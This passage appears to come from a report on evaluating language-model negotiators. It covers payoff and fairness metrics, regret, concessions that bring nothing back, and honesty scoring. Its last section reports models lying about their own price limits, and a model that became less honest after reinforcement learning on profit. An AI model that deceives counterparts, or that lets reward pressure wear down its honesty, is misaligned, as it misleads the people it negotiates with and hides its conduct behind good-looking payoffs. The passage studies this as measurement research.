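Gemma's rise in payoff from 6.04 to 10.93 comes entirely from the moderate opponents (fair, tit-for-tat and conceding), because the training pool for v2 has no others. If the breakdown rate covers all five opponents equally, and Gemma never made a deal with the greedy and hardball ones, then its deal rate with the three moderate opponents rose from 50% to 67%, and its average payoff per deal rose from about 12 points to 16.

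A deal worth 16 points could reflect excellent cooperation, because both sides can average about 16 or 17 if each takes the types it values more than the other does. It could also mean that Gemma took about two thirds of everything, perhaps mostly from the conceder. The relative advantage of +0.17 suggests that Gemma came out ahead of these opponents, but its size is unreliable. If the greedy opponent made only one stray deal, that deal would count as −1 for that opponent and lower the average over the five opponents by 0.2. The study therefore shows that Gemma learned to earn more from moderate opponents, but not whether it did so by cooperating with them or taking advantage of them.

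Qwen's results on v1 look more like conditional cooperation. After both stages, Qwen refused the opponents that demand 7 and 8, but its relative advantage is negative, so the moderate opponents must have earned more than Qwen did when negotiating with it. Qwen was therefore neither taking advantage of these opponents nor holding out for most of the 10 units.

On the same assumption about the breakdown rate, Qwen reached a deal in two thirds of its rounds with moderate opponents and earned about 4.3 units per deal. If it yielded equally often to the two aggressive opponents and claimed everything they left, its exploitation scores of 1.50 before training and 2.00 after imitation would be consistent with yielding to them in 30% and 40% of rounds. Its payoff rose at both stages, so payoff alone could not have shown that imitation made Qwen yield more and reinforcement learning stopped it.

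Qwen still failed to agree with moderate opponents in about a third of rounds. The safety score counts these failures only as part of the overall breakdown rate, where refusing the hard opponent counts the same as failing to reach a deal with the fair one. Someone who wants to improve the policy needs to tell the two apart.

### Fairness and regret in the same test

Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues (2025) measured both competitiveness and fairness in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*. They tested nine language model variants, players trained by reinforcement learning, and simple scripts at dividing items that the two sides value differently. One script, named Tough, was a rigid negotiator.

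Smithline and colleagues used the candidates as each other's opponents and estimated each one's regret at equilibrium, with bootstrap resampling to show the uncertainty. To measure cooperation, they added *welfare*, which is the joint payoff, and *envy-freeness*, which means that neither side would prefer the other's items to its own.

Envy-freeness is useful because it doesn't require comparing one side's points with the other's. In the demand game, where all units are alike, a side envies its partner whenever it gets fewer units. When values differ, a division that looks unequal can be envy-free. Suppose one side values a book at 8 and a hat at 1, and the other values a book at 2 and a hat at 4. If the first side gets one book and the second gets two hats, neither envies the other, because swapping would lower each side's payoff from 8 to 2.

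OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o had the best combination of welfare and fairness and were also the least exploitable, so a fair negotiator is not necessarily easy to exploit. Regret helps to tell a fair model from an exploitable one, because a model that gives away too much has high regret, meaning that a tougher candidate would have earned more in its place. But regret at equilibrium covers only one mixture of opponents, and generosity that barely lowers a model's payoff there could lower it a lot against a mixture with more scripts like Tough.

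Tough exposed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models. More detailed strategic instructions reduced obvious mistakes, so some of them came from the prompt.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025. Both have had several successors, so these rankings are too old to use for choosing a negotiator today. Including a rigid script like Tough in a test is still useful. A model can look generous and fair when it plays other language models, and playing it against the script can show whether it also refuses when it should.

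### Concessions that bring nothing back

The final division of the surplus doesn't show how a side came to accept it. A seller who gets 40% may have traded well from a weak position or made concessions without getting anything in return, so Cosentino and colleagues examined the individual turns of a negotiation.

In the experiment, a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase, such as price, delivery date and warranty. Both are copies of Qwen3-235B, and DeepSeek-R1 was used to check the results. In some runs, one or both sides receive a ranked list of what the other side cares about. A skilled seller who knows that the buyer badly wants a certain model of car would offer it in return for a higher price.

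| Who has the other side's list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

(Zero is the utility of walking away, and 1 is the side's ideal contract.)

When only the seller had the list, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The informed side did worse, even though the rise in the sum suggests a small success for cooperation. If the averages cover only completed deals, as they do in the study's second experiment, that rise is also misleading. When failed negotiations are counted as zero, informing the seller lowers the sum from 0.95 to 0.87, because more negotiations fail.

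The sellers had not misunderstood the buyers. The models' written reasoning usually identified the other side's priorities correctly and early. To see what happened next, Cosentino and colleagues compute two numbers each time an agent revises its offer:

concession = Σ max(0, *d* × Δ)

own gain = (1/*K*) Σ sign(θ) × Δ

The first formula sums over every term the agent mentions when it reasons about the other side. Δ is how far the agent moved its offer on that term, as a fraction of the possible range, and *d* is the direction it believes the other side prefers (+1 or −1). The second formula covers the *K* terms that matter most to the agent, and sign(θ) is the direction the agent prefers (+1 or −1).

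Suppose a seller's two main priorities are price and down payment, and the buyer wants a low price. The seller lowers the price by 10% of its range, a concession of 0.1. If the down payment stays the same, the seller's own gain is (−0.1 + 0)/2 = −0.05. If the seller also raises the down payment by 30% of its range, the gain is (−0.1 + 0.3)/2 = +0.1. The concession is the same size in both cases, but the seller gets something in return only in the second.

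In the experiment, a side's own gain was typically near zero or negative in turns with a concession. It was lowest when only that side had the other's list. When the two sides wanted different options for features such as the model or the interior, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases. On average, sellers who gave way on the model or interior sold for within $1,000 of the price that other sellers got.

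One possible remedy is to require both sides to name a concession and a matching demand before each offer. When Cosentino and colleagues tried this, failed negotiations among informed agents rose from 13% to 20%, and their completed deals were no more efficient. Each proposal looked like a sensible exchange, but successive proposals did not build on one another.

These two measures infer the model's beliefs about the other side from its written reasoning, which may not reflect what determines its offers. With a scripted opponent, the evaluator knows the opponent's true preferences and can use those instead. A long run of concessions without any gain is then good evidence that a policy is conceding for nothing, even if the final division looks reasonable.

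### Honesty and credulity

A policy can also reach a fair-looking division by misleading its counterpart. Miceli-Barone and colleagues tested five models in price negotiations of up to six rounds. In each round, both sides submitted a price and a message at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint if the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. Each model bargained with a copy of itself, and in some runs only one side knew the other's price limit.

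GPT-5.2 then rated the transcripts for honesty and credulity, each from 0 to 4. For honesty, 0 means outright lies about the side's own limit, and 4 means full openness even when this hurts the side's own result. For credulity, 0 means complete distrust and 4 means complete trust. The table shows how far the *uninformed* side finished ahead, as a share of the surplus, and each model's average honesty score.

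| Model | Uninformed buyer's lead | Uninformed seller's lead | Honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 1.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.41 | 0.29 | 1.11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.33 | 0.25 | about 1.36 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.19 | 0.33 | about 1.36 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.17 | 0.30 | about 1.36 |

Bargaining theory predicts that the informed side will take most of the surplus, but the opposite happened with all five models. The uninformed side got the better price even though the informed side misled it and it was mildly credulous, with scores between 2.25 and 2.69.

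The offers explain most of this. In about two thirds of negotiations, the uninformed side opened beyond the other's true limit because it didn't know the limit. With full information, this happened in 5% to 7% of negotiations. Not knowing the limit therefore worked like committing to a tough position. The informed side opened slightly more softly and conceded more, much as Cosentino and colleagues' informed sellers did. When the researchers removed the messages from GPT-5.2's negotiations, the uninformed buyer's lead shrank by about half, while the uninformed seller's lead hardly changed.

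A model can therefore mislead a credulous opponent without exploiting it or gaining anything, so payoffs are needed to tell whether deception helps the deceiver. The effect may also depend on the pairing, since each model faced only itself. The smaller Qwen3-8B did not show the effect before training.

After training on its own profit, Qwen3-8B got better prices but became less honest, by 0.35 points as a buyer and up to 0.72 as a seller, even though deception was not part of the reward. Payoff would show this as an improvement, and an exploitation score would not show the drop in honesty because it measures only what opponents do to the policy.

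Payoffs are also a poor way to distinguish models that bargain with themselves. Averaged over both roles and all conditions, each of the five models earned about half of the surplus, and their payoffs differed by no more than about 0.01. The models differed almost entirely in honesty. An even split can come from two candid negotiators or from two that mislead each other equally well, so showing that a policy cooperates requires checking what it writes.

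Honesty scores depend on which model judges the negotiations. Miceli-Barone and colleagues had a second model, GLM 5.2, rate 11,760 of the negotiations again. The two judges ranked the experiments almost identically by honesty, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but they applied different thresholds for when a misleading statement becomes a lie. Comparing two policies with the same judge is therefore more trustworthy than relying on any single honesty score.
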